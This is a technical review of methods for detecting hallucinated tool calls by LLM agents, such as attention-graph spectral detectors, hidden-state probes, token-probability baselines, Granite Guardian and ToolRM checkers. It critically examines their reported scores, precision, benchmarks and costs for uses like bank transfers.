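Noël and colleagues treat the tokens as points in a graph and the attention weights as links between them. They average the weights across each layer's attention heads, then average the two directions between each pair of tokens, which leaves one link per pair. The main measure is how well connected the resulting graph is.

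Suppose four tokens form a chain, and every link between neighbours has a weight of 1. The graph's Laplacian is a matrix with one row and one column per token. Its diagonal holds the total weight of each token's links, and every other cell holds minus the weight of the link between two tokens:

```
 1  -1   0   0
-1   2  -1   0
 0  -1   2  -1
 0   0  -1   1
```

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414. The smallest is 0 for any graph. The second smallest, the Fiedler value, measures how well connected the graph is. It is 0 if the graph is in separate pieces, and close to 0 if only a weak link connects two parts. Weakening the middle link from 1 to 0.1 lowers the Fiedler value from 0.586 to 0.095.

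To calculate the Fiedler value, we assign each of the four tokens a number, so that the numbers add up to 0 and their squares add up to 1. Each link contributes its weight times the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends, and the Fiedler value is the lowest total that any choice of numbers can reach. With −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, only the middle link joins different numbers, so the total is 0.1 × 1² = 0.1. Slightly different numbers lower it to 0.095. If the middle link has its full weight, the first set of numbers gives a total of 1, and the best choice gives 0.586.

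A low Fiedler value can result from length as well as from a weak link. A chain of eight tokens has a value of only 0.152 even when every link is at full strength. Real attention graphs have many more links than a chain, so length will affect them differently. But Noël and colleagues report no baseline that uses only the length of the call or the features of the request, so their detectors, like other probes, may partly be recognising hard requests.

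### Two detectors built from the same numbers

The exact calculation took 3.3 seconds per call. An approximation that keeps only each token's nearest neighbours in the graph cut this to 19 milliseconds.

At every layer, the team computes the Fiedler value and four related measures, such as the sum of the eigenvalues and how evenly they are spread. A model with 32 layers therefore produces 160 numbers. The per-layer detector passes all of them to a classifier made of 200 small decision trees. A tree can learn a rule such as "the Fiedler value at layer 20 is unusually low".

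The whole-trajectory detector first summarises how each measure changes from the first layer to the last, using statistics such as its average, slope and range. A logistic regression then takes these summaries as input. This version can detect a faint trend across many layers, but the summaries do not show which layer was unusual.

The hidden-state probe in the comparison is the Amazon design, extended from the last layer to eight evenly spaced ones.

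### Scores on the Glaive data

The team took 750 to 1,000 requests per model from Glaive, the dataset Healy and colleagues used. They trained on 70% of the calls, chose settings on 15% and tested on the other 15%, with the same split for every detector. The table gives the AUROC on the test calls, with 95% confidence intervals from repeatedly resampling those calls.

| Model | Hidden-state probe | Attention, per layer | Attention, whole trajectory |
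|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.922 (0.873–0.963) | 0.918 (0.857–0.971) | 0.856 (0.784–0.919) |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.967 (0.935–0.990) | 0.918 (0.858–0.969) | 0.894 (0.827–0.950) |
| Llama 3B | 0.947 (0.908–0.980) | 0.957 (0.922–0.985) | 0.896 (0.833–0.944) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.948 (0.909–0.982) | 0.933 (0.885–0.974) | 0.905 (0.854–0.955) |
| Phi-4 Mini (3.8B) | 0.969 (0.934–0.999) | 0.924 (0.865–0.972) | 0.432 (0.327–0.543) |
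| Llama 8B | 0.848 (0.778–0.911) | 0.870 (0.811–0.922) | 0.888 (0.831–0.935) |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.882 (0.824–0.933) | 0.917 (0.873–0.959) | 0.907 (0.853–0.953) |

These scores are high, and the hidden-state results are close to the 0.92 to 0.98 that Yeats and colleagues got on Glaive with a simpler probe. Two separate teams have found that hidden states carry a strong signal on this dataset.

The split between training and test data may make the task too easy, because the same function can easily occur in both parts. Calls with an identical reference call always land in the same part, and Noël and colleagues conclude that no prompt template appears in both. But a request to convert 100 dollars and a request to convert 200 dollars have different reference calls, so one can land in training and the other in testing. This could matter a lot, since MICE lost roughly a third to a half of its average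 utility on functions it had not seen in training.

A developer with no labelled calls can use a simpler version, which sets a threshold for each layer from a small unlabelled sample and takes a majority vote across layers. It reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.81, about the same as summed token probabilities scored in the Oxford and Apple benchmark.

### A detector with 98% recall that flags nearly everything

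The seven-model study reports only AUROCs, so readers can't tell how many correct calls its detectors would stop. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026), an earlier paper by the same lead author, shows why this matters. Noël tested attention measures on 1,000 Glaive calls from each of three models. In the main result, a single measure at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B caught 213 of 217 wrong calls (98.2% recall).

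That detector's precision was 23.6%, which means it flagged about 900 of 1,000 calls, including roughly 690 of the 783 correct ones. Flagging nine calls in ten at random would catch about 90% of the errors, and the detector's AUROC of 0.541 is barely better than chance. The paper nonetheless describes the detector as near-perfect.

Combining several measures worked much better. For Mistral 7B, five measures together had an AUROC of 0.900 and caught 82% of the wrong calls with a precision of about 60%. For Llama on financial requests, three measures reached 86% recall and 81% precision, but precision was that high partly because Llama got 61% of those calls wrong. The detector also flagged about 32% of the correct calls. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would be only 19% in a system where 8% of calls are wrong.

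### Does the best detector depend on model size?

Noël and colleagues recommend choosing the detector by model size. They suggest the per-layer attention detector for models with up to 3 billion parameters or at least 14 billion, and the whole-trajectory version at 8 billion. Their table doesn't support the recommendation for models with up to 3 billion parameters, since the hidden-state probe scored higher on three of the four. They acknowledge this for the two smallest models when discussing the results, but leave it out of their final recommendation.

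Not needing hidden states is a small advantage of using attention, because anyone who can read a model's attention weights is running the model and can read its hidden states too.

The differences between detectors are also much smaller than the uncertainty. Each model's test set is 15 per cent of 750 to 1,000 calls, or only about 110 to 150. If 30 of 150 calls are wrong, the AUROC compares 30 × 120 = 3,600 pairs of one wrong and one correct call. A lead of 0.010, like the attention detector's on Llama 3B, is then 36 pairs. Moving one wrong call past 36 correct ones in the ranking would produce that lead.

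For every model, the intervals of the two best detectors overlap. Overlap alone doesn't prove that the two are equally good, because both are tested on the same calls and may make errors on the same ones. A better method is to resample the data many times and compute the difference between the detectors each time. Bhandari and Lingthep do this, keeping all calls from the same task together. Noël and colleagues report no such comparison.

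Then there is the problem that size and model family change together. The only 8B model is a Llama and the only 14B model is a Phi, which the team ran in a compressed 4-bit form. To isolate size, they ran a second experiment on three Llama models, with about 437 calls each and eight layers per model:

| Model | Hidden-state probe | Attention, per layer | Attention, whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
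| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.886 | 0.570 (0.43–0.70) | 0.552 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.919 | 0.665 (0.51–0.80) | 0.612 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.916 | 0.839 (0.73–0.93) | 0.719 |

The attention detectors do improve with size here, and the per-layer version's rise from 1B to 8B looks too large to be chance. But the hidden-state probe scores highest at every size, including 8B, where it came last in the main experiment. Its 8B score rose from 0.848 to 0.916, which Noël and colleagues attribute to the small sample. They may be right, but this shift of 0.068 is larger than the gap between the best two detectors for any model in the main table, so if chance can move a score that far, it can also change how the detectors rank.

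The team attributes the per-layer detector's lower scores to using only eight layers, but that doesn't fully explain the drop for the small models. On the 1B model, the detector used half of the 16 layers, and its score fell from 0.918 to 0.570. On the 8B model, it used only a quarter of the 32 layers, but its score fell only from 0.870 to 0.839. The 1B model lost the smallest share of its layers but had the largest drop of the three, so something else must have contributed. The smaller sample could be a cause, but the team didn't test this.

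The explanation for the main result has a similar gap. Noël and colleagues argue that the signal is concentrated in a few layers of small models but spread thinly over the layers of the 8B model, where the decision trees overfit. The trees did overfit, with an AUROC of 1.000 on the training calls and 0.870 on the test calls. However, the paper gives layer-by-layer results only for the 8B model, where the best layer's Fiedler value reached 0.74. The best of the five measures reached 0.773 for the 1B Llama and 0.767 for the 3B, which is too close to 0.74 to show the sharp contrast the explanation requires.

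Yeats and colleagues found a different pattern, in which hidden-state probes improved with model size. Their probes scored about 0.08 higher on Phi-4 than on smaller models, whereas Phi-4 had the second-lowest hidden-state score in the seven-model study. The two teams used different layers and classifiers, and Yeats and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 Mini because those models made too many errors. For now, a developer choosing a detector would learn more from testing two detectors on a few hundred labelled calls than from the model's parameter count.

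### The collapse on Phi-4 Mini

The whole-trajectory detector scores 0.432 on Phi-4 Mini, the lowest number in the main table. Noël and colleagues attribute this to grouped-query attention. In ordinary attention, each head compares a query for the current token with a key for each earlier token to get weights, then uses those weights to combine a third set of vectors, the values. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share one set of keys and values. Phi-4 Mini has 32 query heads and eight such sets, according to the paper, so four heads share each set. They argue that this sharing makes the attention patterns so similar that the Laplacian carries no useful information.

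This account has several problems. The paper describes the three Llama models as having the same kind of grouped attention, yet the whole-trajectory detector scored 0.856 to 0.896 on them in the main experiment. Heads that share keys still compute their own queries, so their attention weights can differ. If grouped attention had ruined the Laplacians, the per-layer detector should have failed too, since it uses measures from the same Laplacians, but it reached 0.924 on Phi-4 Mini.

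The failure therefore probably arises when the detector summarises the measures across layers, perhaps because of a bug or a few extreme values, but this is a guess. The results do contradict the paper's advice to avoid this detector on every model with grouped-query attention.

### Combining detectors and moving to BFCL

Attention and hidden states might catch different errors, so the team also combined the two scores:

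combined score = α × attention score + (1 − α) × hidden-state score

They tried 41 values of α between 0 and 1 and kept the one that did best on the validation calls. The combination's AUROC ranged from 0.020 below to 0.004 above that of the better single detector. For five of the seven models, the best α was 0.10 or less, so the combination was nearly the same as the hidden-state probe alone. Classifiers trained on both sets of inputs did no better, though they had only about 700 training examples, each with around 100,000 hidden-state values.

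One result looks inconsistent with this. The attention detector alone caught 14% to 31% of the wrong calls, while the hidden-state probe alone caught at most 7%. These figures may not mean that the two complement each other, because the paper gives no false-alarm rates at those thresholds, and a detector can catch more errors by flagging more calls.

The team then tested three models on 500 harder BFCL requests, using detectors trained on single calls:

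| Model | Attention, per layer | Hidden-state probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.894 (0.764–0.986) | 0.898 (0.750–1.000) | 0.898 (0.759–1.000) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.742 (0.565–0.896) | 0.800 (0.626–0.945) | 0.838 (0.693–0.952) |
| Llama 8B | 0.842 (0.719–0.942) | 0.679 (0.538–0.828) | 0.842 (0.716–0.944) |

Combining raised Qwen's score by 0.038, so the paper's statement that combining never helps is too strong. But the intervals are so wide that the gain could easily be noise. The test also omits the whole-trajectory detector, so it can't confirm the recommendation to use that detector at 8B.

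Noël and colleagues say that all these requests need two to four calls, and take the scores as a sign that the detectors work for several calls as well as single ones. But in one of the three BFCL groups they drew on, each request needs only a single call, to the right function from a list. It is unknown how much of the success comes from that group.

### Do token probabilities and sampling work at all?

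The conference abstract from Noël and colleagues gives an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.62 for token log-probabilities and agreement among five samples, across all seven models. Other studies disagree:

| Study | Requests | Token probabilities | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noël and colleagues | Glaive | 0.51 to 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.51 for four models, 0.82 for one |
| Noël | Glaive, general requests | 0.71, 0.79 and 0.28 (perplexity) | Not tested |
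| Healy and colleagues | Glaive | Not tested | 0.72 to 0.90 |
| Ye and colleagues | BFCL, four groups combined | 0.71 (average), 0.76 (sum) | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Yeats and colleagues | BFCL | 0.62 at about 8B, 0.80 at 70B (perplexity) | Not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues | Tool calls, five models | Unavailable for closed models | 0.57 to 0.62 (closed), 0.76 to 0.81 (open) |

Healy and colleagues report precision and recall, not AUROC, so the AUROC in their row is converted from their results. A yes-or-no detector has an AUROC of (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate)/2. Their recall of 0.44 to 0.79, with almost no false alarms, gives an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.90. So the disagreement is not just a result of different measures.

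*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) falls in the middle, with scores of 0.67 for token entropy and 0.62 for semantic entropy on Qwen3-4B.

**The near-chance claim is overstated.** The paper's table covers only five of the seven models, leaving out Phi-4 Mini and Llama 8B. Two of its entries also reverse the usual direction of the score. For Phi-4, calls with higher token probabilities were more often wrong, which gave an AUROC of 0.346 in the usual direction, but the table shows 0.655. For Gemma, calls on which the samples agreed were more often wrong, which gave an AUROC of 0.180, but the table shows 0.820.

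An AUROC of 0.180 is far below chance, so agreement is a strong signal on this model, but in the wrong direction. A bank that trusted it would execute the worse calls and hold the better ones. Someone with labelled calls could reverse the score and have a good detector. Noël found a similar reversal in the earlier paper, where perplexity had an AUROC of about 0.28 on Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Zhao and colleagues also saw reversals with borrowed probabilities, which together is good evidence that the direction can change with the model and the data.

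**Some of Noël's perplexity and log-probability figures are inconsistent.** Perplexity is *e* raised to the negative average log-probability, so over the same tokens the two measures must rank calls identically and have the same AUROC. But Noël reports AUROCs of 0.71 for perplexity and 0.54 for average log-probability on Llama's general requests, and 0.79 and 0.61 on Mistral's. Either the two measures covered different tokens or one of them contains an error. The seven-model study shares a code repository with Noël's paper, so its log-probability scores may have the same problem, but neither paper confirms this.

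**Averaging instead of summing explains little of the difference between scores of 0.76 and 0.51.** In the Oxford and Apple benchmark, the sum beat the average by at most 0.06 on any set of requests.

**Sampling settings could explain more.** When Ye and colleagues used five samples instead of ten, semantic entropy's score on the combined requests fell by 0.03. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced it by 0.05. If those losses add up, a score of 0.74 becomes 0.66. Noël's earlier paper used a temperature of 0.3, which reduces disagreement between samples even more. If a token has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1 and there is only one alternative, five samples will all contain it 59% of the time. At 0.3, its probability rises to 0.9993, and all five contain it 99.7% of the time. The seven-model paper doesn't report the temperature for its five samples, so this explanation is a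 plausible guess.

It also doesn't explain why Healy and colleagues got much better results from only three samples. They used the same dataset, so the choice of Glaive over BFCL can't be the main reason for the difference. The later study has no sampling result for Llama 3.1 8B, the obvious model to compare, and doesn't mention the earlier sampling scores. Those scores look like the least reliable figures in the table, given their perfect precision and inconsistent error rates.

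**Labeling may cause some of the reversals.** Noël and colleagues count an answer that their software can't parse as a hallucinated call, while Ye and colleagues drop such answers. If a model often gives unparseable answers, and the software treats five of them as agreeing with one another, then perfect agreement would go with a "hallucinated" label and the score would be reversed, as it was for Gemma. This is only a guess, because the paper doesn't give the number of unparseable answers. In the Oxford and Apple benchmark, such answers were too rare to matter much.

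Bhandari and Lingthep avoid this problem by comparing four signals only on records that contain a valid tool call and a usable value for all four. Running that comparison on both Glaive and BFCL, with the same models and sampling settings, would settle much of the dispute.

The best-supported explanation is that the models differ a lot. For models of about 8 billion parameters, Yeats and colleagues report a perplexity AUROC of 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.22. That range is wide enough to include models on which perplexity works well and others on which it points the wrong way. An average near 0.5 across several models can therefore hide strong signals in both directions. Zhao and colleagues find that sampling fails on models that give nearly the same answer every time.

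### Training can make mistakes look confident

Part of the difference between models may come from how developers train them. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the perplexity of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's correct and wrong decisions before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model had to choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for more information and saying that it couldn't help.

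The measure was the overlap between the perplexity distributions for correct and wrong decisions, calculated as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It is 0% if perplexity separates correct decisions from wrong ones completely, and 100% if the distributions are identical. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the overlap from 34.5% to 70.2%. Accuracy improved from 69% to 72%, but the remaining mistakes became much harder to spot from token probabilities. The paper's introduction describes 34.5% and 70.2% as the share of cases in which the model was wrong but had low uncertainty, but the definition in the results section shows that they are overlaps.

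Their remedy is to make part of the reward depend on the gap in perplexity between the wrong and the correct decision:

*c* = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/0.1))

The value of *c* is 0.73 if the wrong decision's perplexity is 0.1 higher, 0.5 if the two are equal, and 0.27 if it is 0.1 lower. The reward is therefore larger when the model is more uncertain about wrong decisions. Training with this reward brought the overlap back to 35.3% and raised accuracy to 81%.

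Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the rate at which the model wrongly answered without a tool fell from 25% to 5%, but the rate of hallucinated tool calls, the error that can move money at a bank, rose from 6% to 18%.

Zhou and colleagues tested this effect on one small model and only for the decision whether to call a tool, so it may not extend to invented account numbers. None of the conflicting studies controlled for how their models were trained. But the result gives developers a reason to recheck a detector based on token probabilities whenever they update the model, even if the new version makes fewer mistakes. A threshold that worked before the update could let through most of the remaining errors.

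## Models trained to judge tool calls: Granite Guardian and ToolRM

A checker reads the proposed call as text, so it also works with closed models, which rarely expose their token probabilities or hidden states. A general-purpose model can act as a checker with a suitable prompt, but a small model trained for the job costs less to run on every call.

IBM's Granite Guardian is a small model trained to judge tool calls, and it answers yes or no. In IBM's tests, the latest version has a balanced accuracy of 79%, which could mean stopping about a fifth of correct calls. Two research projects from 2025, both named ToolRM, trained models to pick the best of two or more candidate calls. The models do this well, but it is easier than deciding whether a single call should run.

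### What a checker reads and returns

For the transfer to Anna Keller, a checker receives the customer's request, the definitions of `transfer_funds` and the other tools, and the proposed call. Granite Guardian outputs "yes" if it classifies the call as hallucinated and "no" otherwise. IBM's ToolRM outputs a score that is higher for better calls. The other ToolRM writes a critique and selects a call.

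A yes-or-no answer can also give a score if the developer runs the checker on their own machines. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2025), who built Granite Guardian, add up the probabilities of every variant of "yes" among the most likely tokens, do the same for "no", and calculate:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60, "yes" 0.15 and "No" 0.20, the score is (0.60 + 0.15) / (0.60 + 0.15 + 0.20), or about 0.79. A bank can then set its own threshold for the score.

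The model card for the current version, IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (April 2026), defines a hallucinated call as one that breaks the tools' format or doesn't match the request. This includes invented functions, invalid values and arguments that don't exist, so it overlaps with what a schema check catches. In IBM's example, a user asks for 15 comments on a video, and the call puts the video's number in `video_id` although the tool expects `aweme_id`. The card for an older version, *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B*, lists a 99% probability that this call is hallucinated. A schema check that rejects unknown arguments would also catch this call.

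IBM's definition is less clear about values the user never mentioned. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* is stricter and treats a value as hallucinated if the user never supplied it, explicitly or implicitly, even if it is correct. Suppose a customer gives no date for a transfer and the assistant fills in today's. The stricter rule could flag the call, while IBM's probably would not, because today's date doesn't conflict with the request.

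Developers can also write their own criteria for Granite Guardian 4.1 in plain English. For example, a bank could require every account number in a tool call to appear in the conversation or in an earlier lookup. The bank would have to test this rule itself, because IBM's scores for function calls apply only to the built-in definition.

### Granite Guardian's scores by version

The first Granite Guardian models (Padhi, Nagireddy et al., 2024) checked for harmful content, attempts to bypass safeguards, and answers that a source document didn't support. IBM added the check for function calls in version 3.1.

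The 4.1 card compares the versions on FC-RewardBench, a set of correct and incorrect calls that IBM built for its ToolRM project. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong calls the checker flags and the share of correct calls it lets through. A checker that flags nothing scores 0.5, however rare wrong calls are. For a yes-or-no detector, balanced accuracy equals AUROC. The latest score of 0.79 is therefore roughly comparable to the 0.76 that summed token probabilities reached in the Oxford and Apple benchmark, though the requests and the wrong calls were different.

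The table applies each version's score to the earlier example of 1,000 calls, 80 of them wrong. It assumes the checker errs at the same rate on wrong and correct calls, so a score of 0.79 means it misses 21% of wrong calls and flags 21% of correct ones.

| Version | Balanced accuracy | Wrong calls caught | Correct calls flagged | Flags that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 8B | 0.64 | 51 | 331 | 13% |
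| 3.2, 5B | 0.61 | 49 | 359 | 12% |
| 3.3, 8B, with reasoning | 0.71 | 57 | 267 | 18% |
| 3.3, 8B, without reasoning | 0.74 | 59 | 239 | 20% |
| 4.1, 8B, with reasoning | 0.78 | 62 | 202 | 24% |
| 4.1, 8B, without reasoning | 0.79 | 63 | 193 | 25% |

Even with the latest version, about three of every four flags would be false alarms. The real recall and false-alarm rate could be quite different, because many combinations of the two give the same balanced accuracy. A checker with 68% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate also scores 0.79, and it would flag 92 correct calls. One with 98% recall and a 40% false-alarm rate has the same score but would flag 368 correct calls. A bank needs both rates to estimate how many customers it would interrupt.

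In both versions that offer reasoning, the model scored lower when it reasoned before answering, although the gap of 0.01 in version 4.1 could easily be chance. If IBM scored both calls for all 1,500 requests in the benchmark, the standard error is less than 0.01, so the improvement from 0.74 to 0.79 is probably real.

A schema check alone could match some of these scores. Of the benchmark's 1,500 wrong calls, 124 have a missing required argument, an unknown argument, a wrong type or a broken format, all of which a schema check can catch. Another 403 have the wrong function name, which it catches only if the function doesn't exist. If all the correct calls fit their schemas, a schema check would have a balanced accuracy between 0.54 and 0.68. Versions 3.1 and 3.2 score within that range, so they may be no better than a schema check on this benchmark. Versions 3.3 and 4.1 clearly do better.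 But a bank would run the schema check first, and the overall score doesn't show how well the model catches the errors that remain, such as the 650 wrong argument values.

### Training on mistakes made to order

Training a checker requires examples of wrong calls, and an easy way to get them is to corrupt correct ones. For example, a developer can have a language model alter a correct transfer call by changing the amount from 250 to 2,500, dropping an argument or swapping the function. The original is labeled "correct" and the altered version "wrong", so nobody has to find real mistakes or label them by hand.

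Padhi and colleagues used this approach for answers based on documents. They gave a model a document, a question and the right answer, and had it write a plausible wrong answer. IBM describes the training data for function calls only as synthetic, but the 3.1 card names Mixtral-8x22B as the "teacher model" that generated the errors for two of its test sets. This suggests that the training errors came from a similar process.

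Version 3.1 was better at detecting these artificial errors than real ones. Its AUROC was 0.92 and 0.88 on the two test sets with errors from Mixtral, but 0.67 to 0.83 on six groups of BFCL requests, where the wrong calls were actual mistakes by function-calling models. The requests also differed, so the type of error may not explain the whole gap.

At least part of it, though, may be because a model that has to insert a mistake can pick one unrelated to the request. Real mistakes are often plausible, such as using the account number of the next person on the list of payees. A checker may also learn patterns specific to the model that wrote the errors, which won't help it detect a different model's mistakes. A bank should therefore test a checker on wrong calls made by its own assistant.

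*CAST* (2026) creates labels for actions in longer tasks without corrupting anything. Several language-model agents check each action for unsupported information, broken rules and wrong tools, and explain the verdict. An action is labeled "correct" only if it passes all the checks. The rules could include a bank's daily transfer limit, which would not appear in the request or the schema. But the labels come from language models, so a checker trained on those labels can learn the models' mistakes.

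### IBM's ToolRM learns from real mistakes

Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRM*, trained their checkers on mistakes that models had made. They ran 11 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on requests from public datasets. From the answers that differed from the reference call, they picked one per request. This gave 180,000 pairs, each with a correct call and a wrong one: 85,000 from single requests, 85,000 from longer conversations and 10,000 where the system lacked the information to answer.

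The models might have memorized answers from these public datasets during their own training, so the team replaced function and argument names with random strings.

The checkers are Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Agarwal and colleagues replaced the final layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number, called a reward. Models of this type are called outcome reward models because they judge a finished answer and not the steps that led to it. If the correct call has reward *r₁* and the wrong call has reward *r₂*, the model's probability of preferring the correct one is:

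P = e^*r₁* / (e^*r₁* + e^*r₂*)

Training raises this probability. With rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, it is 82%.

The team built FC-RewardBench from 1,500 single BFCL requests to test the checkers. Each request comes with its reference call and a wrong call from one of 25 models, which have up to 685 billion parameters. In one example, the only mistake is a `player_count` of 5 when the request requires 6. A checker gets credit for preferring the correct call, so guessing scores 50%.

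Six general-purpose models with 70 to 685 billion parameters all scored above 80% when asked to choose between the two calls. The 7B and 14B versions of ToolRM beat all of them, and even the 1.5B version beat gpt-oss-120B. Most existing reward models, trained on human preferences for ordinary text, did worse. These results are good evidence that a small model can learn to compare tool calls well. They can't be compared directly with Granite Guardian's balanced accuracy on the same benchmark, because Granite Guardian judged each call separately.

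### Why ranking two calls is easier than approving one

A checker can rank two calls correctly just by scoring the better one higher, but to decide whether to approve a single call, it needs a score threshold that separates good calls from bad ones across all requests.

A checker can look much better when it is tested on ranking calls than on classifying them. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong calls form two bell curves of equal width, and the best threshold classifies 79% of each correctly. If we draw one correct and one wrong call at random, the checker classifies both correctly only 62% of the time (0.79²). But it ranks them in the right order about 87% of the time, because it can rank them correctly even when both scores fall on the same side of the threshold.

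Ranking calls for the same request is easier still, since anything that makes the request hard affects both scores. ToolRM's training formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of −3.0 and −4.5 give the same 82% as 2.0 and 0.5. But the better call in the first pair has a lower reward than the worse call in the second, so no single threshold would separate correct from wrong calls in both pairs.

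Agarwal and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a penalty, 0.01 × (*r₁* + *r₂*)², which pushes the rewards in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. The penalty is about 0.06 for rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, and about 0.56 for −3.0 and −4.5. This should make rewards more comparable across requests, but all three main experiments used the rewards for ranking rather than for stopping calls.

One of those experiments did rank calls from different requests. The team scored 16,000 training examples with the 14B checker, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the best half, and compared it with a model fine-tuned on a random half. Average accuracy across six tests was 62.5% with the best half and 58.4% with the random half. However, all of the net gain came from two of the tests, both from the API-Bank benchmark, where the model fine-tuned on the random half had become much worse than the original Llama.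 Average accuracy on the other four tests was nearly the same for both models, so this is only weak evidence that rewards are comparable across requests.

### The ToolRM that writes critiques

The other ToolRM comes from the University of Macau and Alibaba's Qwen team. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to score single calls, but it learned to imitate the distribution of scores in the training data and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks, so they switched to comparing pairs of calls. The first model's poor results are direct evidence that judging a single call is harder to learn than comparing two.

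ToolRM's training data comes from requests in seven public datasets, each answered by five models. A fixed rule scored every answer from 0 to 1 by the share of argument names and values that matched the reference. Requests were dropped if none of the answers, or all of them, were fully correct. The final set contains 30,000 pairs in which one answer scored higher than the other, selected to favour complex requests.

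The higher-scoring answer in a pair can still be wrong. If the reference call sends 250 euros to DE-4471, a call that sends 250 euros to DE-4417 scores 0.5, and one that sends 2,500 euros to DE-4417 scores 0. The checker should prefer the first call, even though a bank should not execute either one.

The team trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote an assessment of both answers and chose one, earning a reward of 1 if the choice was right and 0 otherwise.

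Li and colleagues thought strong checkers could spot the wrong calls in FC-RewardBench too easily, so they built a harder benchmark, TRBench-BFCL. It has 2,983 pairs and includes multi-turn tasks, and its wrong answers come from seven strong models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall figures below are averages weighted by the size of each part of the benchmark.

| Checker | Output | Overall accuracy | Multi-turn tasks |
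|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before training | Critique and choice | 57.6% | 33.5% |
| The same model after training (ToolRM) | Critique and choice | 71.9% | 52.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | Critique and choice | 59.4% | 41.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Critique and choice | 64.2% | 41.0% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Number | 71.2% | 61.2% |

Training raised the 4B model's accuracy by 14 points and put it ahead of much larger models, although newer models have since replaced those larger ones. But it beat InternLM2-7B-Reward, a reward model with no special training on tool calls, by only 0.7 points, or about 21 pairs, and InternLM2 did better on the multi-turn tasks.

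The scoring favours models that output a number for each call. A checker that writes a choice is tested on each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it is right both times, so random guessing scores 25%. Order can't affect a model that scores each call separately, and random scores would get 50%. Testing both orders is still useful, because a checker whose verdict depends on which call comes first isn't reliable.

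### Choosing the best of several calls

Since these checkers are good at ranking, a natural use for them is best-of-*n* sampling, where the model writes several calls and the system runs the one with the highest score. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with 32 candidates per request. The 14B checker raised Qwen3-0.6B's average accuracy over five benchmarks from 39.5% to 64.4%, slightly above Qwen3-32B's average with one greedy answer.

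Stronger models gained much less. The next table shows BFCL accuracy with one greedy answer and with the answer the 14B checker picked as the best of 32. The xLAM-2 models are specialised for tool use.

| Model writing the calls | Overall, greedy | Overall, best of 32 | Multi-turn, greedy | Multi-turn, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.7% | 61.1% | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7% | 67.1% | 26.4% | 31.5% |
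| Qwen3-32B | 69.2% | 70.6% | 38.3% | 39.6% |
| xLAM-2-8B | 71.1% | 72.5% | 67.0% | 61.6% |
| xLAM-2-32B | 76.3% | 76.5% | 65.3% | 63.3% |

The checker made multi-turn results worse for both xLAM-2 models, by more than five points for the smaller one. The 7B checker also lowered Qwen3-32B's overall score from 69.2% to 68.3%. Using thirty-two candidates and a checker is therefore not worthwhile for a model that is already good at tool calls.

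Li and colleagues found similarly modest gains on 823 requests from another benchmark, ACEBench. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote up to 16 candidates, their checker improved accuracy by 3.2 points over no selection, and by 1.3 points over the same checker before training. Using the checker's critiques to revise a single answer raised accuracy more, by 11.4 points over no critiques, though an untrained checker already provided 9.4 of those points.

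Best-of-*n* can help only if the candidates differ and at least one is right. The closed models that Zhao and colleagues sampled wrote nearly the same call every time, which leaves a checker almost nothing to choose from. Best-of-*n* also always returns a call, so if all 32 candidates contain an invented account number, the bank sends money to the number in the highest-scoring call unless a separate threshold stops it.

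### Shared mistakes, delay and cost

A separate checker helps most when it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. If 80 of 1,000 calls are wrong and the checker misses 21% of those 80, about 17 wrong calls get through. But if 40 of the 80 come from a misreading that the checker shares, and it approves all 40 and misses 21% of the rest, about 48 get through.

It is unclear how often this happens with these checkers, because their headline scores average over mistakes from many models. IBM fine-tuned Granite Guardian 4.1 from Granite 4.1 8B, and both ToolRM projects started from Qwen models. A bank whose assistant runs on a Granite or Qwen model has some reason to choose a checker from another family. But if an earlier lookup returned the wrong Anna Keller, any checker that trusts the lookup will approve the transfer.

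The delay depends largely on how much the judge writes. A reward model reads the call once and writes nothing, so it should take about as long as scoring the call with another model's token probabilities, a fraction of a second. Granite Guardian without reasoning writes only a few tokens. The critiques in Li and colleagues' revision experiment averaged 1,111 tokens, down from 3,211 before training. At 100 tokens per second, that is about 11 seconds to check a transfer call that takes 40 tokens to write. A system can limit this delay by reasoning only about calls flagged by a quick first check, as Claude Code's permission checker does.

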